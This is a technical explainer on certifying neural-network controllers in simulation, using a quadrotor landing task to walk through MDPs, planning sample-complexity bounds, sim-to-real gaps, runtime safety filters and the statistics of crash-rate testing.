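# Certifying learned AI controllers in simulation before deployment

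## What would it mean to certify a controller in a simulator?

A controller is a rule that picks a machine's next action from its sensor readings. Engineers long wrote such rules by hand. Many now train a neural network instead, and do much of the training in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings would respond. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give two reasons to train in simulation: a learner can try unsafe actions without real risk, and simulated experience is often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to collect. Both reasons apply equally to testing. Certifying a controller in a simulator means using simulated runs, alone or with other evidence, to support a guarantee about how it will behave once people rely on it.

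For example, in *Ask to Land*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to land a half-kilogram quadrotor on whatever object a user names. In their simulator, the controller landed on 98% of stationary platforms and 92% of moving ones. They then tested it on a real drone, with ten trials per stationary platform. It succeeded in 29 of 30 landings on the kinds of shape used in training, and in 48 of 60 on other objects, such as books and chairs.

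An operator flying near people would want much more than that. Suppose the operator asks for evidence, at 95% confidence, that such a controller crashes in fewer than 0.1% of landings. Suppose also that each landing is an episode of 100 steps and the drone receives one command per step. At the 30 commands a second that Sun and colleagues used, an episode covers roughly the last three seconds of a descent.

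### A landing as a decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. A state includes everything about the present that affects what happens next: the drone's position, speed, tilt and rotation, the platform's motion, and the wind. In the system of Sun and colleagues, an action consists of a total thrust and three rates of rotation. The next state is uncertain because a gust may or may not arrive, so the transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after a given action in a given state. The reward is a number that scores each step.

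A policy is a rule for choosing actions in an MDP. Control engineers more often call it a feedback controller, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. In practice, a controller rarely receives the whole state. The landing network receives a 64-by-48 mask that marks the target in the camera image, plus thirteen numbers describing the drone's motion and the target's place in view. It gets no reading of the wind, though the wind is part of the state and affects what happens.

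The model represents a crash as a state that the drone stays in, whatever commands follow. A safe touchdown can be a second state of this sort. Checking the drone's state at step 100 is then enough to tell whether the landing ever went wrong.

The value of a policy from a starting state s is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards scaled down by a factor γ per step:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

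If the reward is 1 for every step outside the crash state and 0 inside it, and γ is 0.99, as in Sun and colleagues' training, a controller that never crashes has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. In general, this sum is 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the value. The weight on rewards falls gradually, with no sharp cut-off at the horizon. A reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much.

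Discounting makes value an awkward measure of safety. A crash at step 10 takes about 90 of the controller's 100 points away from it, while a crash at step 100 takes only 37. If every crash comes at touchdown, where one would expect a landing drone to crash, a shortfall of 0.1 points corresponds to a crash rate of 0.27%, nearly three times the operator's limit, though it might look like 0.1%. A better measure for the operator's purpose gives an episode a score of 1 if it contains a crash and 0 if it does not, with no discounting, because the average score is then the crash probability.

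### What one can ask of a simulator

Much of the theory of planning assumes a kind of simulator called a generative model, a term unrelated to generative AI. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, define it as a randomized algorithm that takes any state and action and returns the reward and a next state sampled according to the transition probabilities.

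Kearns and colleagues place a generative model between two other ways of knowing an MDP. A full table of transition probabilities gives more information, but it is impractical for the drone. Twelve numbers describe the drone's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, so even ten levels for each give a trillion states, without counting the platform and the wind. A single continuous run with no way back, such as a real flight, gives less information. Kearns and colleagues call this "irreversible" experience. With a generative model, a tester can put the drone half a metre up and tilted by twenty degrees, cut the thrust, see what follows, and repeat the query a thousand times. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, calls this the most favourable way of collecting data, since the queries are independent and can be made in any order.

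Practical simulators usually don't allow free choice of state. Yin, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, explain why with the example of a robot arm that moves objects. Its simulated state is a list of positions, orientations and velocities, and a planner that fills in the list freely will often produce something physically impossible, such as two objects occupying the same space. A drone with one leg already inside the platform would be equally impossible. Most simulators do support saving a checkpoint and returning to it. Yin and colleagues call this local access, meaning that one may query any action, but only from a starting state or a state that an earlier query returned. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) adds that most learning algorithms use only ordinary runs from the start, and that free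 choice of state appears mainly in theoretical work. The later classification in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps these distinctions and adds an arrangement in which runs may also begin from a prepared distribution of states chosen to aid exploration.

Ordinary restarts are enough to estimate the crash rate of a finished controller. The tester runs an episode, records the outcome and starts again. Checkpoints are useful for studying near misses, because the tester can go back to the moment before one and play it forward many times to see how often it turns into a crash.

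### What goes into a certificate

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) defines a performance certificate as an interval that contains the true average of some score with a prescribed confidence. For crashes, only the upper end of the interval matters. The issuer must specify the measure, the threshold, the confidence level, the test distribution and the assumptions. If any of these is incomplete, the number may not have a clear meaning.

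The measure needs a precise definition of "crash". In some of the failures that Sun and colleagues recorded, the drone touched down on a small platform and then tipped off it. An operator has to decide in advance whether that is a crash, and whether it counts if it happens after step 100. A controller that hovers for all 100 steps also avoids crashing, but it never lands. For this reason, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with the safety of learned simulators, calls for safety and capability figures to be reported side by side. It also calls for declaring the model version and who has authority to intervene, since a drone with a human pilot ready to take over is a different system from a drone without one.

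*CORE-RL* (2026), which proposes a reliability test for controllers treated as black boxes, distinguishes the threshold from the confidence level, which are easy to confuse because both are percentages. The threshold is the highest failure rate that the operator will tolerate, here 0.1%. The confidence level describes how reliable the testing method is. At 95%, the method may yield an upper bound below the true failure rate in at most 5% of the test campaigns that use it. The procedure is to run N episodes, count the failures, compute the upper bound by a standard exact formula (the Clopper–Pearson bound), and certify the controller only if the bound does not exceed the threshold. Few runs give a loose bound. Ten successes in ten runs, the best result on any one platform in the drone trials, still give an upper bound of about 26% at 95% confidence.

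The test distribution is the mix of starting heights, platforms, winds and lighting conditions from which the tester draws the episodes. A controller's crash rate depends on this mix. In the real drone trials, the same controller succeeded 97% or 80% of the time, depending on what it had to land on. An overall rate can also hide a high crash rate in rare conditions. If one landing in a hundred is in high wind, and one in twenty of those ends in a crash while all other landings succeed, the overall crash rate is 0.05% and the controller passes.

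The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the episodes are independent draws from the declared mix and that nobody changes the network after the test. It also needs to cover the particular network the operator will fly. Tangri and Calliess point out that some methods for safe transfer from simulation provide a guarantee for the training procedure, under assumptions about how far reality may differ from the simulator, but none for the individual policy it produces.

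### Near-optimal, good enough on average, never unsafe

Three different claims go by the name of a guarantee, and evidence for one of them may be worth little for another.

Planning theory mostly proves near-optimality. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best that any policy could achieve. This standard is relative, so even an optimal controller can fail the operator's requirement, as it would if high winds made the best possible controller crash in 1% of landings. A small ε can also allow too many crashes. On the 100-point scale above, a controller within one point of a flawless one could crash at touchdown in 2.7% of landings, 27 times the limit. Conversely, a slow controller that wastes its battery may be far from optimal, on any reward that counts time and energy, and still crash rarely enough to pass.

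The operator's requirement is a limit on an average. Reinforcement learning researchers often write such requirements as a constrained MDP, in which the expected total of some cost must stay under a limit. If the cost is 1 on entering the crash state and 0 otherwise, without discounting, the expected total over an episode is the crash probability. A policy that is "safe" in this sense can still crash occasionally, which the operator accepted by setting the limit at 0.1% rather than zero.

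A claim that the drone never enters a forbidden state is much stronger. Schoellig and colleagues explain it through forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if every run that starts inside the set stays inside it. To support the claim, the set must exclude forbidden states and any state from which the drone can no longer avoid one. For example, the quadrotor of Sun and colleagues can brake at about 20 metres per second squared with all four motors at full thrust. Falling at 3 metres per second, it needs some 23 centimetres to stop, so at a height of 20 centimetres it is intact but certain to hit the ground too fast. Proving invariance requires a model of the dynamics and a limit on wind strength. No number of crash-free random runs can replace the proof, since any finite number is compatible with a small enough crash probability. Schoellig and colleagues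 list no intrinsic guarantee of this kind for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error without a model of the dynamics. Engineers who want one have to add something, such as a filter that overrides dangerous commands.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) similarly grades safety claims into three levels: constraints that a system is guaranteed to satisfy, constraints it satisfies with a stated probability, and constraints its design merely encourages. A penalty for crashing in the training reward, on its own, only encourages the controller to avoid crashes. The 0.1% requirement belongs to the middle level, where testing has a real chance of showing whether a controller meets it.

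### From simulated runs to real landings

Suppose, then, that the tester runs the controller in the simulator and observes a crash rate p̂. The operator cares about p_use, the crash rate in daily service. Two other rates lie between them: p_sim, the rate that endless simulated runs would show, and p_test, the rate of the real drone under the conditions of the test. The four are tied together by simple arithmetic:

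p_use = p̂ + (p_sim − p̂) + (p_test − p_sim) + (p_use − p_test)

Each bracket is a step in the inference, with its own source of error. To certify the drone, the tester needs an upper bound on every bracket, and the sum of these bounds and p̂ must be less than 0.001. The allowed 5% chance of error must also cover all the steps together. If two of the bounds are statistical and each may fail with probability 2.5%, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as the full 5%.

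The bracketed term p_sim − p̂ is sampling error. It is the easiest of the three to reduce, because it shrinks as the number of simulated runs grows and runs are easy to produce. More runs of the same kind do not change the other two terms.

The difference p_test − p_sim is the sim-to-real gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can mislead a tester. The tester gets false confidence if the simulator is more benign than reality, and false alarms if the simulator produces failures of its own. The paper uses "fidelity" for how accurately a model represents selected properties of the real system, so a simulator can have high fidelity for thrust and low fidelity for cameras. In the drone trials, the simulator represented delay more accurately than vision. Sun and colleagues measured a delay of about 120 milliseconds,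 or between three and four commands, between the real drone and the computer that steered it, and built that delay into the simulator before training. But the simulator also supplied a clean mask of the target with only some artificial noise added, whereas on the real drone two vision networks had to find the target in a camera image. Most of the failed landings on stationary platforms began with errors in that mask. Small errors of this sort at each step can also build up over the hundred steps of a landing.

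Distribution shift, a difference between the situations tested and those met in service, accounts for p_use − p_test. Sun and colleagues took the drone's velocity from an indoor motion-capture system, and they list strong outdoor wind and cluttered backgrounds among the problems they have not addressed. An operator could not use better statistics on the indoor landings to predict how the drone behaves in a gusty car park. Chen and Weng's certificate likewise concerns the average over conditions encountered during testing, so even when valid it bounds only p_test. Before deployment nobody has a sample from actual service, so any argument about p_use − p_test must rest partly on assumption. The operator can make the assumption easier to defend by restricting the service, for example by forbidding landings above the highest wind speed in the tests.

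## What do sample-complexity bounds for planning guarantee?

Planning theory deals only with the simulator. Its basic quantity is the sample complexity of planning, the number of queries to a generative model that a planner needs to produce an ε-optimal policy. Researchers now know how this number grows for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. It is large and rises with the number of states, so much of the other work in the field studies how to plan when there are too many states to list.

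### The plug-in method

The simplest planner, known as the plug-in method, uses the generative model to build a table of estimated transition probabilities, then plans as if they were exact. It queries the simulator N times for each state-action pair, counts how often each next state came up, and divides by N. If cutting the thrust at a certain height and speed led to a hard impact in 300 of 1,000 queries, the table gives that outcome a probability of 0.3. The table and the rewards together define the empirical MDP. The planner solves this with a standard method such as value iteration, which starts with a rough value for every state and repeatedly replaces it with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the expected discounted value of the next state.

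The resulting policy is optimal, or nearly so, for the table. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved how good it is in the MDP that produced the samples. Write S for the number of states, A for the number of actions and δ for the allowed probability of failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at least 1/2, the theorem covers any ε up to 1/√(1−γ). It requires that the number of samples per pair satisfy

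N ≥ cγ · log( cSA / ((1−γ)δ) ) / ( (1−γ)³ε² )

where c is a fixed constant. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the plug-in policy π̂ satisfies

V^π̂(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε − 9ε_opt/(1−γ)

from every starting state s. Here V*(s) is the best value that any policy could achieve from s, and ε_opt measures how far the planner stopped short of solving the empirical MDP exactly. At γ = 0.99 the last term is 900 times ε_opt, so the planner has to solve the table to within about a thousandth of a point to keep that loss below one point. This takes computing time but no new samples.

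Since N counts the samples for one pair, the total is about SA/((1−γ)³ε²), leaving out constants and logarithms. With a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 on the 100-point scale, there are 10⁷ pairs that each need about 10⁶ samples, or 10¹³ in total. A simulator running a million steps a second would take nearly four months to generate them.

The number of transition probabilities in such an MDP is also 10¹³, because each of the 10⁷ state-action pairs has a million possible next states. A planner doesn't have to estimate all of these well, because it needs only the average value of the next state, which is much easier to estimate than the whole distribution. If ε = 10 is good enough, the total number of samples falls to 10¹¹, or 10,000 per pair, and most of the million possible next states may never come up for a given pair. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the plug-in policy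 can be near-optimal even when the estimated transition table is far from the true probabilities.

### How the bound came down

The earliest result in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of methods is from Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 1999. Their bound has (1−γ)⁷ where the modern bound has (1−γ)³, so the example above would require 10²¹ samples instead of 10¹³. Their result also holds only for a restricted family of MDPs.

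*Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013) reduced the exponent to three by using a limit on the variance of a run's total reward. In the example, the total reward lies between 0 and 100, so its variance is at most 10,000, and the individual steps share that variance. Spread evenly over an effective horizon of 100 steps, it comes to 100 per step, a standard deviation of 10. The estimated average value of the next state may then be off by about 10/√N at each step. These errors could add up to 1,000/√N, and N = 10⁶ is enough to bring the sum down to 1. An estimate based only on the 100-point range of values would allow an error of about 100/√N per step, or 10,000/√N in total, and would require N = 10⁸.

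The 2013 result gave this rate for estimating the optimal values, but not always for finding a good policy. A policy that picks whichever action looks best according to slightly wrong values can lose more than the error in those values, by a factor of up to 1/(1−γ). The proof ruled out this extra loss only when ε was below roughly 1/√((1−γ)S). With a million states and γ = 0.99, that threshold is 0.01 points, and reaching it takes 10¹⁷ samples.

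Agarwal and colleagues raised the limit on ε to 1/√(1−γ), or 10 points in the example. The planner picks a policy that looks good in the table, so its choice depends on the table's errors, which made the proof harder. To handle this, the proof takes one state at a time and copies the empirical MDP, making that state a dead end with a fixed payoff. The values in the copy do not depend on the samples drawn at that state, so ordinary bounds on averages apply to them. With the right payoff, they also match the values in the original empirical MDP.

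*Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) then extended the guarantee to the whole scale of ε, up to 1/(1−γ). Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee starts at about SA/(1−γ)² samples, which is 10¹¹ in the example. Li and colleagues lower this to SA/(1−γ), or 10⁹, by adding a little random noise to the rewards or by choosing actions more conservatively. They also analyze undiscounted episodes of fixed length H, which fit a landing better. If the dynamics may differ from one step to the next, the plain plug-in method needs about SAH⁴/ε² samples. For a million states, ten actions, 100 steps and ε = 1, that is 10¹⁵.

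In 2025 Matthew Zurek and Yudong Chen showed that the discounted case needs neither the noise nor the conservative choice, though their bound had extra logarithmic factors. Their 2026 paper, *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removed those factors and gave explicit constants. Its upper bound for the example at 95% confidence is about 3 × 10¹⁷ samples, or some 9,500 years at a million steps a second. Its lower bound is about 2.4 × 10⁹ samples, or 40 minutes. The two bounds match up to constant factors, but here the constants differ by a factor of about a hundred million. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, so the true requirement probably lies well inside this range. For planning a test campaign, the figure of 10¹³ can serve as a guide to how the number of samples grows, but not as a forecast.

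### Why no planner can do much better

The lower bound rests on hard-to-learn MDPs, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues built from states that mostly lead back to themselves. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the process stays there with probability p and otherwise moves to a state with no reward. The first state's value is 1/(1−γp). With γ and p both at 0.99, this is about 50, and a change of only 0.0004 in p changes it by 1. Even a standard error as large as 0.0004 in the estimate of p requires about 62,000 samples. Repeating the calculation with p = γ and general ε gives a count proportional to 1/((1−γ)³ε²), the same cube as in the upper bound. A planner that has to find the good action among many such states needs roughly this many samples for each state-action pair.

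Zurek and Chen report gaps in the 2013 proof and supply a new one. The new proof applies to planners that fix in advance how many samples to draw for each state-action pair. For planners that adapt their sampling as they go, the known lower bound has the same cubic factor but a smaller logarithmic factor.

The worst-case lower bounds show that some MDPs of a given size need this many samples, but the MDP for a particular drone may need far fewer. The upper bound holds for every MDP of that size, so it doesn't get smaller when the drone's MDP is easy.

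Zurek and Chen's theorem also bounds the error in the estimated optimal action values. An operator can therefore use the same samples to estimate how good the best policy is, and hence how good the planner's near-optimal policy is in absolute terms. But the estimate has to be accurate enough for the operator's limit. A 0.1% limit on crashes at touchdown corresponds to a shortfall of only 0.037 points, and reaching ε = 0.037 would take about 750 times the 10¹³ samples. The 10¹³ figure is also for only a million states, which is very few for a drone. With the trillion states of a coarse grid, even ε = 1 would take 10¹⁹ samples, and the grid would be only an approximation, because it treats all the states in a cell as behaving alike.

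Chen and colleagues note that such sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings, and that many classical methods that learn without a model, including standard versions of Q-learning, do not achieve the best possible rate in some regimes. A theorem about the plug-in method therefore may not hold for the algorithm that trained the controller.

### Sparse sampling

Kearns and colleagues found a way to plan without visiting every state. Their planner picks one action for the current state, then plans again from scratch at the next state, so it never computes a whole policy.

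To pick an action, the planner builds a look-ahead tree. It queries each of the k actions C times from the current state, which gives kC next states, and repeats this from every new state until depth H, where it sets all values to zero. Then it works back towards the root. At each node, it averages the C values under each action, discounts the average, adds the immediate reward, and keeps the highest result. At the root, it returns the action with the highest result.

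The calculation does not depend on the number of states. The planner uses the C sampled next states only to estimate an average, and the error of that estimate depends on the number of samples and the range of the values. This holds even in a large MDP, where the samples may all be different and give little information about the full distribution. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. The depth does not depend on the number of states either, because discounting makes rewards beyond a certain depth negligible.

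The trouble is the size of the tree. The bound on the running time is of order (kC)^H for each action chosen, and the theorem sets the depth and width as follows:

V_max = R_max/(1−γ) and λ = ε(1−γ)²/4

H = log_γ(λ/V_max), rounded up

C = (V_max²/λ²) · ( 2H · ln(kHV_max²/λ²) + ln(R_max/λ) )

In an easy case, γ = 0.9, there are two actions, rewards are at most 1, and ε = 1 when values can reach 10. Then λ is 0.0025, H is 79, V_max²/λ² is 16 million, and C is about 5.5 × 10¹⁰. Each node has 1.1 × 10¹¹ children, so a tree with 79 levels has about 10⁸⁷² nodes. If only γ changes, to 0.99, the exponent exceeds 28,000. For a drone that receives 30 commands a second, the planner would have to finish this calculation before every command.

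Kearns and colleagues describe ways to shrink the tree. Sampling less at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less, reduces the running time to its square root, here about 10⁴³⁶. Merging nodes that represent the same state helps when few states are reachable. In a deterministic simulator, one query per action is enough, so the tree has about 2⁷⁹, or 6 × 10²³, leaves.

But no planner can avoid exponential growth on every MDP. The proof uses a binary tree in which each action means going left or right. A single leaf, chosen at random, carries a reward, and nothing higher in the tree indicates which leaf it is. To choose correctly at the root, a planner has to find that leaf, and the number of leaves doubles with each level. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the tree is about 43 levels deep and has about 9 × 10¹² leaves. Real landings are different because the signs of a bad approach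 usually appear well before touchdown. The theorem for sparse sampling doesn't use such signs. It assumes little more than bounded rewards and a generative model, so its bound has to hold for the tree as well as for landings.

The planner in *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) draws one shared set of next states for each layer, instead of sampling separate branches, and evaluates all candidate actions against it. For each action, it weights each state by how likely the action was to lead there, relative to how likely the planner was to draw it. Because the samples do not multiply from one layer to the next, their number grows polynomially with the horizon rather than exponentially.

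This works only if the next states that an action can lead to overlap well with the shared set. Otherwise a few samples will carry nearly all the weight, which an engineer can watch for while the planner runs. Computing the weights also requires a probability density for the next state, which many physical simulators lack because their randomness has fewer dimensions than their state. For instance, a gust described by one random number can move the drone's twelve-number state only along a curve. For such simulators, the paper blurs each next state over a small neighbourhood and bounds the resulting error, assuming that values change smoothly from state to state. That assumption is hard to defend near the ground, where a small difference in speed can separate a landing from a crash.

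### When values are linear in known features

The other way to deal with many states is to assume that their values follow a pattern. The action-value function of a policy, Q^π(s, a), is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose that an engineer supplies d features, numbers such as height, speed squared or distance from the platform's centre, computed from the state and the action. Suppose also that the action values are a weighted sum of them:

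Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

The planner then has to find d weights instead of a table entry for every state-action pair. With 100 features, this could be far easier than the cases above, depending on which policies have action values of this form.

The weakest version of the assumption concerns only the optimal policy, and it is not enough to make planning efficient. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that, in the worst case, a planner still needs a number of queries exponential in either the number of features or the horizon. This is true even though anyone who knows the optimal action values can act optimally by picking the action with the highest one. The bound holds even with a full generative model, so it also holds for local access, where the planner can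 restart only from states it has already reached.

The construction relies on a geometric fact. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. The proof defines exponentially many actions, gives each one such direction as its features, and makes one action correct without telling the planner which. The correct action earns a good reward and ends the episode. A wrong action leads to the same choice one level deeper and earns nothing until the last level, where the reward is random and its average depends only exponentially weakly on which action is correct. The planner therefore learns almost nothing from wrong guesses and has to try a large share of the actions.

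The proof needs this huge set of actions. A drone with four commands at ten levels each has a large but fixed number, 10,000. *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (Weisz, Amortila and colleagues, 2021) studies small action sets under the related assumption that the optimal value of each state is linear in the features. Its planner needs a number of queries polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where δ is now the acceptable loss in value. With few actions, this avoids the exponential, and local access is enough. The bound is still far from practical, since (dH/δ)^A is 10⁴⁰ for 100 features, 100 steps, ten actions and a loss of one point. The paper also leaves open whether the computing time is similarly bounded.

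According to *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026), other planners that rely on linear optimal action values also need either a fully deterministic system or a fixed margin between the best action and the rest, and the margin must be combined with deterministic dynamics or local access to a simulator. Wind rules out deterministic dynamics for a drone, and a fixed margin is doubtful because two almost equal thrust commands have almost equal values.

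The strong version of the assumption is that every policy has linear action values, with weights that may differ from policy to policy. Yin and colleagues showed that planning under local access then takes only polynomially many queries and polynomial computing time. Their planner keeps a core set of state-action pairs. It runs the current policy many times from each pair, fits the weights to the observed total rewards, and uses the fitted values to improve the policy. If a run reaches a pair whose features differ too much from those in the core set, the fit may be inaccurate there, so the planner adds the pair and starts again. With d-dimensional features, the planner can add only a limited number of pairs, however many states the MDP has.

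Weisz, György and colleagues (2022) improved the bound in *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^{\pi}$-realizable MDPs*. Their planner uses about d/((1−γ)⁴ω²) queries, where ω is an accuracy setting, and its policy loses at most about (ε_fit + ω)√d/(1−γ), where ε_fit is the best linear fit's largest error over all policies, states and actions. With 100 features, γ = 0.99 and a perfect fit, guaranteeing a loss of at most about one point requires ω = 0.001 and therefore about 10¹⁶ queries, again without constants and logarithms. That is more than the 10¹³ for a million listed states, but it stays the same for a trillion states or a continuum.

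The fit has to be extremely good. In this example the loss is 1,000 times ε_fit, so an error of 0.001 points on a 100-point scale causes a loss of one point. A better algorithm would not help much. The same paper proves that, in the worst case, guaranteeing a substantially smaller loss α takes a number of queries exponential in dε_fit²/(α²(1−γ)²). In this example, that expression equals 100 when ε_fit is 0.01 and α is 1.

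### Can anyone check the assumptions?

An engineer can easily find out whether a simulator accepts arbitrary states or only saved checkpoints, and whether its list of states is finite, but linearity is harder to check.

If a theorem requires only the optimal action values to be linear in the features, checking that assumption requires knowing those values, which are what planning is meant to find. One could solve a simplified version of the task, fit the features to that solution and assume that the fit carries over to the full task, but this is a heuristic that the theorems do not cover.

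A tester can refute the assumption that every policy's action values are linear by finding one policy that clearly violates it. The tester picks a policy, estimates its action values from many runs, and looks for weights that reproduce them within the tolerance. Finding such weights proves little, because the bound on the fit must hold for every deterministic policy, and an MDP with a million states and ten actions has 10 to the power of a million of them. Many of these policies are absurd. For example, one cuts a drone's motors in an arbitrary patch of air and flies normally elsewhere. If the dynamics are nearly deterministic, the value of that policy drops sharply at the edge of the patch. A hundred fixed, smooth features cannot reproduce such drops for every possible choice of patch.

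*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) shows that planning can still be computationally hard when linearity is assumed only for a chosen class of policies, such as sensible ones.

Linearity for every policy is certain in some cases. Any finite MDP satisfies it with a separate feature for each state-action pair, but then d equals SA and the advantage is gone. A linear MDP, where the rewards and transition probabilities are themselves linear in the features, also satisfies it. A designer could deliberately build a simulator that way and know that the theorem applies. The drone's simulator, however, computes rigid-body motion, thrust and drag, and those equations don't supply a short list of features with this property.

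### The simulator stands in for the world

All these theorems, whether they use tables, trees or features, bound the policy's performance in the MDP that produced the samples. In the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues, V^π̂ and V* are values in that MDP, and the failure probability δ covers only the chance of unrepresentative samples. The same is true of bounds for the simpler task of evaluating a fixed policy. If the samples come from a simulator, the guarantee applies to the simulator. The 2021 planner of Weisz and colleagues tolerates some inaccuracy, but only in the rewards, and each next state must still be a fresh draw from the true transition probabilities.

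In practice this condition often fails. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) note in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* that the generative model is often learned from limited data, and that its errors can lead to unsafe behaviour. They modify sparse sampling to plan for a robust MDP, which allows for a range of possible dynamics. The standard bounds do not account for errors in the simulator, and extra queries do not help, because they only bring the planner closer to the best policy for the simulator. For the state above that mostly leads back to itself, if the true probability of staying is 0.99 and the simulator uses 0.9904, the estimated value is off by a full point, and even 10¹⁷ queries to that simulator would not reveal the error.

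## Do planning bounds cover a controller that is already trained?

Assume for now that the simulator is exact. The planning theorems give no bound for the drone's landing network, because each theorem covers the policy produced by a particular planner, and none of those planners produced the network. Showing that the network meets a theorem's conditions anyway is nearly hopeless. Testing the network directly is far easier than planning, as long as the test runs were not used to train or choose it.

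### Where a trained network falls short

The plug-in theorem of Agarwal and colleagues comes closest to covering a network that is already trained. It applies regardless of how the planner solved the empirical MDP, so in principle it also covers a network trained by other means, provided that the network's action value in that MDP is within ε_opt of the optimal one for every state-action pair.

The theorem multiplies that shortfall by 9/(1−γ), which is 900 in the example with γ = 0.99. A network that falls 0.1 points short of optimal on the 100-point scale therefore adds 90 points to the permitted loss. A shortfall of 0.12 points adds 108, and the bound then excludes no policy, because no policy can lose more than 100 points.

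An engineer can't read ε_opt off a training curve. The curve shows the average return over runs from the usual starting states, while ε_opt is the worst shortfall over all states, including ones that the drone almost never reaches. Suppose a network is perfect except in one state, which it reaches in one run in a million and where it loses all 100 points. Its average return drops by at most 0.0001 points, too little to notice on the curve, but ε_opt is 100 and the theorem allows a loss of 90,000 points. A flat curve doesn't show that ε_opt is small either, because training can also stall at a poor policy. The sure way to find ε_opt is to solve the empirical MDP and compare the network with the solution, but that solution is already a near-optimal policy.

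A low training loss has similar limits. In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to imitate optimal controllers. They proved a bound on its imitation error over new runs flown by the optimal controllers. They point out that this bound implies neither stability nor near-optimality. When the network controls the system, its small errors lead to states that the optimal controllers never visited.

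### When the planner flies the drone

Kearns and colleagues point out, however, that a planner which picks one action at a time is itself a policy. If the drone runs sparse sampling on board and queries the simulator before every command, the deployed controller is the procedure they analysed. Their theorem guarantees that the policy's value is within ε of optimal from every state. If the simulator is exact, this guarantee holds for the real drone.

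The theorem holds only for trees of the prescribed depth and width, which are far too large to search between commands. It doesn't cover a planner whose tree is small enough to search in time, or a network trained to copy the full planner's choices.

A less demanding approach keeps the network and checks its plans while the system runs. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026), a network proposes a sequence of commands at each step. A filter simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it respects every constraint and its control cost is no higher, within a small tolerance, than that of a stored backup plan. Otherwise the system follows the backup, which is the rest of the previously selected plan with one safe command added at the end. The proof covers any network, however badly trained, because the system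 never follows an unchecked plan. On four simulated tasks, including a quadcopter, the filter accepted 97.2–99.1% of the proposals. On the episodes that both methods completed, the average control cost was within 0.3% of a conventional optimizer's.

This guarantee applies to the network and the filter together. It also assumes that the model predicts the dynamics exactly, with no gusts, and that there is a valid plan at the start. A further condition concerns the region where each plan must end. For the quadcopter, Clement and colleagues checked this condition only numerically, at a dense set of sample points. An operator who has this kind of model and enough computing power on board has good reason to use such a filter. Without both, the remaining evidence about a finished network comes from running it.

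### Testing a finished controller

The plug-in proof was hard because the planner's choice of policy depends on errors in its own samples, and those errors tend to make the chosen policy look better than it is. A tester who draws fresh runs after training avoids this bias and needs only a few lines of arithmetic instead of the proof.

Suppose that the controller's crash probability is ε or more. The chance that N independent landings all succeed is then at most (1−ε)^N. A tester who certifies the controller only after N crash-free landings will therefore wrongly certify a bad one with probability at most (1−ε)^N, and the confidence level is 1 − (1−ε)^N. For the drone, ε is 0.001 and the confidence must reach 95%:

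N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2

So 2,995 crash-free landings are enough. At 100 steps each, that is about 300,000 simulator steps, which take a third of a second at a million steps a second. Planning took nearly four months in the plug-in example, which had only a million states. The number of landings needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of states, even if the state space is continuous. A planner has to compare actions throughout the state space, whereas a tester estimates one average for one policy, using runs that visit each state as often as real landings would. The steps within a landing can depend on each other in any way, because each whole landing counts as a single sample.

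Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes 13,809 landings, less than five times the number needed for 95%. Tightening the crash limit to 0.01% takes more, with 29,956 landings needed even at 95% confidence.

A test that allows no crashes also often fails controllers that meet the permitted rate. A controller that crashes in 0.05% of landings, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 landings without a crash. To have a 90% chance of passing, it must crash no more than about once in 28,000 landings. The tester can instead plan a longer test that allows a few crashes, using the exact binomial bound to set its length. Allowing one crash takes about 4,740 landings, and allowing two takes about 6,290.

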